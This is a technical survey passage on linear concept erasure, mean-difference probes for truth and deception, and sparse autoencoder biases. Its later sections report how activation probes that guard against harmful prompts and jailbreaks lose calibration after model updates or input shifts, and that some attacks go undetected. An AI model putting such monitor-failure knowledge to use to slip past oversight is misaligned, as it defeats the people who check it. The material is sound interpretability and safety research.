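Comparing these options requires knowing exactly which edits erase a concept. Activations X linearly guard a concept Z if no predictor of the form a + w·x achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss that is convex in the predictor's output, such as squared error or the log loss of logistic regression. The definition depends on the intercept a, because a probe without one generally couldn't make the best constant guess.

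Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved in *LEACE* that X linearly guards Z if and only if X has the same mean in every class. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every class label.

The first direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Under squared error with a target of 1, for example, scores of 0 and 2 have an average loss of 1, but their average, 1, has a loss of zero. Now suppose every class has mean μ, and take any linear predictor. Within each class the average score is a + w·μ, so by Jensen's inequality the class's average loss is at least the loss of that single score. The score a + w·μ is the same for all classes. Averaging over the classes,

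E[ℓ(a + w·X, Z)] ≥ E[ℓ(a + w·μ, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor that outputs a + w·μ, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

For the converse, suppose the class means differ. It is enough to find one convex loss for which some linear predictor beats the constant, and log loss will do. Take two classes, with class 1 making up a fraction π of the data. The best constant gives every activation a probability of π. Starting from there, with w = 0, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to w is

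E[(π − Z)X] = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀).

If the class means μ₁ and μ₀ differ, moving the probe's weights slightly from zero in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant predictor was not optimal. Belrose and colleagues prove this for any number of classes.

The covariance condition is the same fact in other notation. If Z_j is 1 for members of class j and 0 otherwise, then

Cov(X, Z_j) = P(Z = j) × (E[X | Z = j] − E[X]).

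The probability is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the shared mean.

The restriction to convex losses matters because accuracy and ranking are not convex losses, so equal class means can still leave a concept partly readable by those measures, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for ranking. A few outliers can pull two class means together while most of the points stay apart. To address this, Haghighatkhah and colleagues proposed projecting along the difference between two Tukey medians, which are central points that outliers move less. The method guarantees a minimum number of misclassifications, but Tukey medians take too long to compute in hundreds of dimensions.

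### The offset does not affect the guarantee

Consider an affine eraser, x → Px + b. Constants drop out of covariances, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P Σ_XZ,

where Σ_XZ is the matrix whose columns are the covariances of X with each class label. The eraser guards Z exactly when P sends every column of Σ_XZ to zero. The offset b does not appear in the condition.

Adding b moves every edited activation by the same amount, and a probe's intercept absorbs such a move, as it does for any dataset.

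For two classes, the columns of Σ_XZ all lie along the difference of class means, so P only has to remove that one direction. Mean Projection removes it, as does SAL if it removes enough directions, but INLP does so only after enough rounds. Belrose and colleagues note that their theorem guarantees that Mean Projection and SAL work, given suitable settings, and that a third method, Fair PCA, does too. All four methods can erase the concept without a constant term.

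### The offset that makes the edit smallest

The offset affects the size of the edit, which Belrose and colleagues measure as the average squared distance between an activation and its edited version. They allow any norm of the form ‖v‖² = vᵀMv, where M is a positive-definite matrix. When M is the identity matrix, this is ordinary length. Other choices of M give more weight to some directions, such as those that affect the model's output more strongly.

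Write each activation as μ + x̃, where x̃ is its deviation from the shared mean. The edit is then

Px + b − x = (Px̃ − x̃) + c, with c = Pμ + b − μ.

The vector c is the distance the eraser moves the shared mean, and it is the same for every activation. Expanding the square gives a term from the deviations, a cross term and a term from c. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations do, which leaves

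E‖Px + b − x‖² = E‖Px̃ − x̃‖² + cᵀMc.

Only the second term depends on b, and it cannot be negative. It is zero when c = 0, so the best offset is

b* = E[X] − P E[X] = μ − Pμ.

With this choice, the eraser can be written as μ + P(x − μ), which subtracts the mean, multiplies by P and adds the mean back. The result holds for every M and every P, so someone who prefers INLP or SAL can add the offset to those methods without losing the guarantee.

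In the example, the linear eraser sends x to (x₁, 0), so its average squared edit is the average of x₂², which is 3² + 1.25 = 10.25. The affine eraser has b* = (0, 3) and sends x to (x₁, 3), so its average squared edit is only the variance of x₂, 1.25. Both erasers guard the concept perfectly, but about seven-eighths of the linear eraser's average squared edit comes from moving the mean. The old probe, with weights (0, 8) and intercept −24, outputs 0 on the affine eraser's output, which corresponds to even odds.

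Leaving out the offset increases the mean squared change to the activations by an amount that depends on how much of the mean lies in the directions P removes. The first coordinate averages 10, but this adds nothing because the eraser doesn't change that coordinate. For an orthogonal projection that removes a single unit direction v, the increase is (v·μ)². If a network's mean activation has length 1,000, a direction with a cosine of 0.01 to the mean has v·μ = 10, so the increase is 100.

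Removing more directions also removes more of the mean. If an orthogonal projection removes m of d dimensions at random, it removes, on average, a fraction m/d of the mean's squared length. The directions removed in concept erasure are not random, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much of the mean is lost when a method needs hundreds of rounds.

In the example, the intercept that INLP discards gives the right constant for erasure only when the classes are equally frequent. The classifier's boundary and the shared mean are then both at 3, so projecting onto the boundary instead of the parallel plane through the origin works. The classifier's intercept also includes a class-frequency term, which an eraser should not have. If A is nine times as frequent as B, this term moves the boundary down to 2.73, while the mean moves up to 3.8. Projecting onto the boundary would then give a squared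 edit of about 1.8, compared with 0.6 for projecting onto the mean.

The post on GPT-2 uses the median as the offset, setting the component along the erased direction to its median instead of zero. The median minimizes the average length of the edit, while the mean minimizes the average squared length. When the classes are equally frequent and similarly shaped, the median and mean will usually be close, and the guarantee holds with either.

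### Why the best projection is oblique

The remaining question is which P makes the first term, E‖Px̃ − x̃‖², as small as possible. Belrose and colleagues derive the answer in closed form and call the method LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

r(x) = x − W⁺ Π W (x − μ).

Here W is the whitening matrix Σ^(−1/2), W⁺ is the matrix that undoes it, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ. If Σ has no inverse, both W and W⁺ use a pseudoinverse, which inverts only the directions in which the data vary. From right to left, the formula centers the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the whitening, and subtracts the result from x.

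For two classes the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference of class means and w = Σ⁻¹δ the direction of the least-squares probe. Then

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ.

LEACE moves each activation along δ, by a distance computed from the probe direction w. An orthogonal projection uses δ for both the direction and the distance, so the two methods agree only when w and δ are parallel. Otherwise, LEACE is an oblique projection, which moves points to the target plane along a direction that isn't perpendicular to it.

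The older argument for orthogonal projections does not hold here, because the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 specifies which directions P must remove but not which plane the edited activations must lie in. LEACE uses the plane closest to the data, but other methods can use a different plane for other purposes. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyzes, keeps the covariance between the activations and a task label unchanged.

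The original example has independent noise, so w and δ are parallel and the orthogonal projection is already optimal. To see the difference, suppose the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8, with everything else the same. The covariance matrix Σ now has rows (25, 2) and (2, 1.25), and w is proportional to (−0.08, 1). A researcher can now use either correction with or without the other:

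| Eraser | New second coordinate | Average squared edit |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, no offset | 0 | 10.25 |
| Oblique, no offset | 0.08x₁ | 5.93 |
| Orthogonal, with offset | 3 | 1.25 |
| Oblique, with offset (LEACE) | 3 + 0.08(x₁ − 10) | 1.09 |

All four erasers guard the concept. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with its best linear prediction from the first, which keeps the part of its variation that is unrelated to the class. For example, an activation with a first coordinate of 15 gets a second coordinate of 3.4 instead of 3.

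In this table, the offset accounts for most of the reduction in edit size, but that depends on the data. Suppose the second coordinate also had noise with a standard deviation of 5, and the correlation were 0.9. The orthogonal eraser without an offset would then have an average squared edit of 35. Adding the offset would lower it to 26, and making the projection oblique would lower it further to 5.75. The covariance correction would therefore reduce the edit by more than twice as much as the offset.

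LEACE is optimal among affine maps that do not use the label of the activation they edit. If the label is available, shifting each class mean to μ and leaving everything else alone changes the activations less. The later "oracle" version of LEACE does this, and its mean squared change would be 1 in all of these examples.

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that removing a concept direction by projecting through the origin is a special case of LEACE, in which the activations have zero mean and identity covariance. Language-model activations are usually far from meeting either condition.

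### Erasing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on short biographies labelled with gender and profession. They took one vector per biography from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and erased gender from it. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance. LEACE was the only method to achieve this while changing the vectors only slightly. RLACE came close, but LEACE ran about a hundred times faster.

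They then trained a new classifier to predict profession from the edited vectors. Its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 79.3% on the original vectors. They also measured the gap in true-positive rates, the difference between the share of women and the share of men in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap's correlation with the share of women in each profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

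The gap did not fall to zero, and the equal-means theorem does not imply that it should. LEACE makes the mean representations of men and women equal over the whole dataset, but the two means can still differ among nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed this with INLP, and in their fairness experiments they trained each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen profession.

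The offset b cannot explain the good profession accuracy, because the profession classifier was newly trained and its intercept could absorb any constant. Unless the intercept was penalized, the classifier would have made the same predictions without b. Much of the early work on erasure also used newly trained classifiers, which may be one reason few people noticed when the offset was absent. Shao and colleagues did warn that feeding projected vectors to a classifier without retraining it can hurt performance, with SAL and with other methods.

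### Erasing part of speech from language models

Amnesic probing feeds edited activations back into a network whose weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues used it to compare LEACE with 20 rounds of INLP, erasing part of speech from BERT one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 of the model's 768 dimensions, and LEACE removed 17. By the rough m/d estimate, INLP would delete almost half of the mean's squared length, while an eraser of rank 17 without an offset would delete about 2%.

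LEACE removes at most k − 1 dimensions because the covariances with k one-hot labels add up to zero, so Σ_XZ has at most k − 1 independent columns. INLP has no such limit because each round removes the directions its classifiers find, whether or not they match the differences between class means.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran a fuller comparison on BERT. They erased three kinds of grammatical label and measured how often the model still predicted the right word:

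| | Syntactic dependencies | Fine-grained parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Mean Projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Projections, INLP | 779 | 765 | 240 |
| Projections, Mean Projection and LEACE | 41 | 45 | 12 |

INLP's large accuracy drops are weak evidence about grammar, because for dependencies and fine-grained parts of speech, the same number of random projections lowered accuracy even further, to just under 5%. With 41 or 45 random projections, accuracy stayed near 94%, so the drops under Mean Projection and LEACE come from the directions those methods chose.

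Giving the correct grammatical labels back to the edited model brought accuracy to about 97% for both Mean Projection and LEACE, whichever labels the method had erased. After INLP, accuracy recovered only to 87% for dependencies and 92% for fine-grained parts of speech, further evidence that INLP had also removed other information.

The difference between Mean Projection and LEACE is more relevant to the offset. For each class, Mean Projection removes the difference between that class's mean and the mean of the rest. These differences span the same space as the columns of Σ_XZ, so in principle the two methods erase the same subspace. Yet LEACE preserved 3 to 7 percentage points more accuracy. It also changed the model's predicted probabilities less, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions of 0.34 for dependencies, compared with 0.89 for Mean Projection. LEACE adds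 both an offset and a covariance correction, so either could be responsible. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues regard the two methods as broadly comparable and recommend trying Mean Projection first because it requires less computation.

### Scrubbing every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer does not keep it out of later ones. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent from the residual stream. Within one attention sub-layer, a linear probe could recover the measure almost as well as without the edit.

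This is partly because they fitted the eraser to the average activation over all tokens of an input. An affine map gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, so editing each token erased the measure from the average. But the guarantee did not cover individual tokens, which could still carry the information that the next attention step combines.

Belrose and colleagues proposed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn. Each edit changes the activations that reach the next layer, including their mean and covariance, so an offset computed from the unedited network would restore the wrong mean. Scrubbing therefore fits each layer's eraser to activations computed with all the earlier erasers applied.

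They scrubbed part of speech from several language models and measured the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, the results were:

| Edit to LLaMA 7B | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Scrubbing with LEACE | 1.73 |
| Scrubbing with SAL | 3.24 |

Both methods prevent linear probes from predicting part of speech, but SAL raises the loss by 2.55 bits per byte and LEACE by 1.04. An estimate of how much the model depends on part of speech would therefore be more than twice as large with SAL as with LEACE. Since LEACE also removes the linear part-of-speech information, at least 1.5 bits of SAL's increase must come from something else.

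The shared mean is a possible but uncertain explanation for the difference. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it accounted for roughly 85% or more of the average squared length. If an orthogonal eraser removed equal shares of the mean and of the variation in such a model, leaving out the offset would make its average squared edit almost seven times as large. But the 85% figure is for averages over whole programs in a different model, and directions that separate parts of speech may contain more variation than most. The loss also may not rise in proportion to the squared edit.

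SAL lacks both the offset and the covariance correction, so the LLaMA results cannot show the effect of each separately. The two-dimensional examples show that either effect can be larger.

The comparisons in *MidSteer* have the same limitation, because the version of LEACE they test again includes both corrections. Gaintseva and colleagues study concept switching, which reverses the component along a concept direction instead of removing it. They turned horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL and measured how much images of unrelated subjects changed, using FID, a distance between sets of images (lower means less change). Reflection through the origin gave 42.7 for cows and 28.6 for dogs, compared with 25.2 and 20.8 for LEACE adapted for switching. For legislators, the most distant subject, reflection gave the lower distance, 24.6 compared with 28.2 for the adapted LEACE.

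None of these comparisons changes only the offset. An easy way to test its effect would be to scrub LLaMA 7B with SAL's matrix P and add μ − Pμ at each layer. If the loss fell from 3.24 to near 1.73, the offset would explain most of the difference, whereas if the loss hardly changed, the covariance correction would explain most of it.

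## 2022 to 2026: concept probes built from class means

Since 2022, researchers have used the difference between class means to look for truth, deception and harmful requests inside language models. Adding the same vector to every activation leaves this difference unchanged, but it can change the threshold a probe needs to give yes-or-no answers.

### Separate means for "Yes" and "No"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without labels. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". Exactly one version is true. A linear probe gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimizes

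(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

A probe that only detects the word "Yes" would also score perfectly. It would output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question, with a loss of zero and no information about truth. To prevent this, CCS computes one mean over all the "Yes" activations and another over all the "No" activations, and subtracts each from its own half:

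x⁺ − μ⁺ and x⁻ − μ⁻.

Both halves now average zero. The equal-means theorem in *LEACE* then implies that no linear probe can predict the ending better than a constant guess, for any convex loss. Subtracting a single shared mean from everything would not achieve this, because the means of the two halves would still differ by μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The probe still has an intercept b, but b has no effect on its answers. CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and compares the result with 0.5, which amounts to asking whether p⁺ is larger than p⁻. Both probabilities come from the same increasing function of a score, and b adds the same amount to both scores. With weights θ, the comparison reduces to

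θ·(x⁺ − x⁻) > θ·(μ⁺ − μ⁻).

The bias b can influence which weights training produces, but the two means set the threshold. Burns and colleagues also rescale each half, which they describe as less essential than subtracting the means.

This threshold works best when "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and "Yes" is correct for 90% of questions. The "Yes" half then averages 0.8 and the "No" half −0.8. After subtraction, the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question are at 0.2 and −0.2 if the answer is yes, and at −1.8 and 1.8 if it is no. A little noise would flip many answers among the questions whose answer is yes. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing the labels in each dataset.

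Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. A much simpler method finds the direction along which the differences between the normalized pairs vary most, then splits them at zero. Its accuracy was 70.1%, so most of CCS's accuracy probably comes from the contrast pairs and the normalization. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) also suggests that the pairs matter more than the consistency loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even after the most prominent difference is removed, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

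CCS probes also transferred between datasets. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets. But Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately, using its own two means. The result is therefore evidence that the direction transfers, but it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold would.

### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark used labelled true and false statements, which makes the direction easy to compute. Their mass-mean probe is

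p(x) = σ(θ·x), with θ = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the means of the true and false statements and σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability. The shared mean cancels from θ, but it is still present in x. In the two-dimensional example, θ is (0, 2), so the scores average 8 for class A and 4 for class B. Both are well above zero, and the probe would assign almost everything to A.

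According to a footnote in the paper, the data are always centered and the probes have no intercept. In the example, centering changes the average scores to 2 and −2, which makes zero the right threshold. The paper's proof about logistic regression also assumes centered data, with the class means at θ and −θ. Subtracting the overall mean puts them there only when the classes are equally frequent, as they are in the paper's main datasets. The cities dataset, for instance, pairs each city once with its correct country and once with a wrong one.

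The paper subtracts each dataset's own mean before plotting. If it also does this in its transfer tests, those tests measure the probe's direction with an offset refitted to each dataset, as in CCS. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

A second version of the probe multiplies θ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix S, which gives the linear discriminant analysis direction. Marks and Tegmark used this version only to classify held-out statements from the training dataset. They used θ alone on other datasets, where the covariance may differ. They also found that adding θ to a model's activations usually changed its true-or-false judgments more than adding a logistic-regression direction did.

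The covariance correction can make a threshold more sensitive to changes in the data. In the version of the example where the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.8, the plain difference misclassifies 2.3% of activations, while the corrected direction, (−0.08, 1), misclassifies only 0.04%. If the first coordinate averages 20 instead of 10 in a new dataset and nothing else changes, the plain probe's error rate stays the same because it doesn't use that coordinate. The corrected probe's scores all fall by 0.8, so it misclassifies 25% of class A. The order of the scores is unchanged, so lowering the threshold by 0.8 would restore the original error rate.

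### Midpoint thresholds and probes with b = 0

The midpoint threshold is an alternative to centering. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses it only to measure accuracy. Its main analysis traces the components that raise a probe's score, using the plain difference between class means without a threshold. A threshold would only shift the score by a constant, so it would not change which components raise the score.

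The missing constant may matter in one step, choosing the layer where a concept emerges. The paper picks the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most. That average includes the shared mean's component along the probe direction as well as half the gap between the classes, so a sharp rise could come partly from a growing shared mean. Using the difference between the classes' average scores would avoid this.

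A midpoint threshold can also misclassify text that belongs to neither class. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) study probes for demographic attributes such as gender. In their basic model, text that mentions no such attribute lies halfway between the two class means, so a midpoint threshold would assign half of it to each class. They measure where this text actually lies for each model and give a correction for when it is not at the midpoint.

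*The Shape of Beliefs* uses a probe with neither a midpoint threshold nor an intercept (b = 0). A small Llama model reads a list of random numbers, and the probe predicts the mean of the distribution they came from, choosing among nine values from 300 to 700. The probe's accuracy rises from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last.

Suppose three classes have means 1, 2 and 3 on a number line, each with noise of variance 1. The best scores are x − 0.5, 2x − 2 and 3x − 4.5, and the probe picks the class with the highest score. Without the constants, the scores become x, 2x and 3x, so the probe picks the third class for every positive x. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the probe still picks the class with the largest weight whenever x is positive. But if the activation had a second coordinate that always equalled 10, weights of −0.05, −0.2 and −0.45 on it would restore the constants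 exactly.

The constants are also unnecessary if they are all equal, since adding the same number to every score does not change which is highest. For equally frequent Gaussian classes with means mᵢ and a common covariance matrix S, the best constant for class i is −½mᵢᵀS⁻¹mᵢ. These constants are equal when the class means are all the same distance from the origin, measured in units of the noise. This is true of means on a circle around the origin, but generally not of means on a line. The paper finds that the activations for different values form a curve, so both explanations are possible for its probes, and it reports no comparison that would distinguish them.

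### Thresholds that fail while the ranking survives

A common measure of how well a probe ranks examples is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. For Gaussian classes with difference of means δ and common covariance S, Hai and Li give it as

AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀSw)),

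where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Neither the intercept nor the shared mean appears. In the original example, a probe that reads the second coordinate has an AUROC of 0.998. Adding 1 to that coordinate for every activation leaves the AUROC at 0.998, but with the threshold still at 3, the share of class B above it rises from 2.3% to 50%.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether something similar happens when a developer updates a language model. They trained logistic-regression probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with its successor, keeping the probe, threshold and test prompts the same. They did this for 16 pairs of public models and used two datasets for two of the pairs, making 18 comparisons.

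The rate of false positives at least doubled in ten comparisons and at least halved in one. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. Five of the comparisons show the range:

| Model update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
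| Llama-3.1-8B, base to instruct | 2.2 | 41.1% → 53.5% | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised to preference tuning | 1.05 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table differs slightly from the ratio of these two rates because it is an average over many random splits.) In the fourth row, the probe missed far more harmful prompts than before. A developer who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed either change.

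Most of the large increases occurred in updates that turned a base model into an instruction-following one. But Shire and Kim used different prompt formats for the two groups of updates, so the type of update may not be the cause.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B themselves, and the results show how much a small difference in the direction of an activation shift can affect the probe's scores. After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the average activation of harmless prompts had moved a distance of 51, measured in standard deviations of each dimension. The movement was almost at right angles to the probe, with a cosine of 0.041, but its component along the probe was still about 2.1. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the distance was 29 and the cosine −0.0013, so the component was only about −0.04. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached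 21 times its target after the safety training and 1.6 times after Alpaca.

Updates usually change the spread of the scores as well as their average, so a new offset is often not enough to account for the change in the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested this on 120 combinations of layer and update in which that rate had changed by a factor of more than 1.5. Accounting for the change in the average score of harmless prompts reproduced the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 32 of them. Also accounting for the change in standard deviation raised this to 103.

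Re-centering the probe's input still helps. At the layers Shire and Kim selected for their probes, updating only the means of the activations gave about three-quarters of the improvement from updating both the means and standard deviations. That figure pools seven updates, and in five of them the improvement was too uncertain to calculate a share for each.

The new mean has to come from a mixture of prompts similar to the one used to train the probes, which was half harmful and half harmless. When Shire and Kim re-estimated the means and standard deviations on a similar mixture, false-positive rates were 1.0 to 1.7 times the target. When they used traffic with 1% harmful prompts, the rates were 5 to 24 times the target, usually worse than with no correction. As in the two-dimensional example with unequal class frequencies, centering moves the boundary toward the mean of the more frequent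 class, here the harmless class.

Resetting the threshold is simpler and requires no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. In the base-model comparisons, this brought the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. In the first row of the table, it also lowered detection from 79.1% to 35.1%, slightly below the original 39.6%, so the apparent improvement had come entirely from a threshold that had become too low.

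Thresholds can fail in the same way when the text changes but the model does not. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations. Thresholds set on Dolly, a curated set of ordinary instructions, produced too many false positives on real users' prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because the Dolly prompts received lower scores. Thresholds set on an equally small sample of real prompts gave fewer false positives, so the size of the Dolly sample was not the cause.

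The errors can go in either direction. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of ordinary training text exceeded a threshold, compared with 12.7% of chat instructions and only 3.8% of answers containing many numbers. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of negative cases flagged 14 of 75 (18.7%) in a test of language-model agents. The sample was small, but the probability of so many by chance was only about 0.2%.

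Changing the threshold can't fix every failure. *Beyond AUROC* reports several types of attack with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a detection rate below 20%, at a threshold set for 5% false positives on real users' prompts. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also produce more false positives. If the scores of both classes were Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.85 would give a detection rate of about 43% at 5% false positives. Unequal spreads, unusual tails, or different harmless prompts in the two measurements could explain the gap.

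*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) finds that changes in the input can make a probe's threshold unreliable without destroying its ranking of harmful prompts. Stronger changes to the surface of the text can destroy the ranking too. For detecting deception, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, compared with 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception afterwards. The difference comes from the probes' directions, so no choice of intercept would remove it.

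### Centered probes can still find the wrong direction

A probe can have the right offset and predict accurately while reading a direction the network does not use. Emneby and colleagues showed this with centered least-squares probes.

One study trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations, using 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". To test a direction, it replaced the component of one person's activations along that direction with another person's. If the model uses the direction for birth years, then replacing the component for someone born in the 1920s with that of someone born in the 1980s should move its prediction toward the 1980s. For comparison, the study used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction specifically so that these swaps change the model's prediction as intended.

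| Direction | Error in predicting birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Least squares, penalty of 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The unpenalized probe had the lowest prediction error on its training data, but swapping along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no swap.

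The explanation involves directions along which activations barely vary. If we rotate the centered activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each coordinate is

covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n),

where λ is the penalty and n the number of examples. Even a coordinate unrelated to birth year has a small covariance with it by chance in any finite sample. Without a penalty, the probe divides this covariance by the variance, so a very small variance can produce a large weight.

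With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, chance gives a typical weight of about 0.01 to an unrelated coordinate with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the typical weight rises to 1.1. The weight is the covariance divided by the coordinate's variance, and a penalty of 10,000 adds 1.25 to that denominator, which lowers the weight to about 0.0001. Centering does not change these weights, because variances and covariances already measure deviations from the mean.

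Testing on new data reveals flaws in some of these probes. In Llama-2-7B, the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, while the penalized probe's error barely changed. Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, for which they could list every possible sequence up to length eight. On held-out sequences, the unpenalized probe predicted the process's state about ten times more accurately than the penalized one, but changing the activations along the unpenalized probe's directions still had almost no effect on the transformer's output.

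As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance with the target. For a concept with two classes, that is the direction of the difference of class means. The plain mass-mean probe is therefore the limit of a very strong penalty, and it avoids dividing by small variances. This may help explain why Marks and Tegmark found that it influenced model outputs more than logistic regression did, although the theory of Emneby and colleagues covers only least squares. In the birth-year experiment, however, the swaps worked best at an intermediate penalty, so the limit is not always the best choice.

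## 2023 to 2025: the pre-encoder bias of sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes and erasers, a sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labelled examples of a concept. The constant it adds after decoding affects what it can represent. Subtracting the same constant before encoding usually doesn't change what it can represent, but it does affect training, and research groups have made different choices about it.

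### The autoencoder and its three biases

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Single neurons in such models often respond to unrelated inputs, and one in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. To find these directions, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. They analyzed one with 4,096 features most closely.

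The autoencoder works in three steps:

x̄ = x − b_d

f = ReLU(W_e x̄ + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder matrix W_e has one row per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so f lists how active each feature is. The decoder matrix W_d has one column per feature, a vector of length 1 that gives the feature's direction. The output x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average of

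‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m),

where m is the number of features. The second term penalizes activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token. The columns of W_d must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink f and lengthen the columns to avoid the penalty.

The encoder bias b_e has one number per feature and works like a probe's intercept. Feature i is active when the dot product of its encoder row with x − b_d exceeds −b_e,i. The decoder bias b_d has one number per coordinate of the activation and is the reconstruction when every feature is off. The pre-encoder bias is the vector added to x before encoding. Bricken and colleagues tie it to the decoder bias by setting it to −b_d, so it adds no parameters. In the autoencoder with 4,096 features, the two bias vectors account for 4,608 of about 4.2 million parameters.

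### What the decoder bias represents

The sparsity penalty does not apply to b_d, so the autoencoder can use b_d to store whatever all activations share without adding to the penalty. In the two-dimensional example, the class means are (10, 4) and (10, 2). Ignoring the noise, an autoencoder with b_d = (10, 3) needs one feature pointing up and one pointing down. Each is active at strength 1 on its own class, so the average penalty is λ. Without b_d, the two features point from the origin to the class means and are active at strengths 10.8 and 10.2, so the average penalty is about ten times larger.

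The best decoder bias is not always the shared mean. For given features, the b_d that minimizes the squared error is

b_d = μ − W_d f̄,

where f̄ is the average activity of each feature. With the two features above, the average contributions cancel and b_d equals μ. But a single upward feature would work just as well if it had strength 2 on class A and 0 on class B. The formula then gives b_d = (10, 3) − (0, 1) = (10, 2), the mean of class B, and the average penalty is again λ. The decoder bias is what remains when the features are off, and ReLU features can only add to it.

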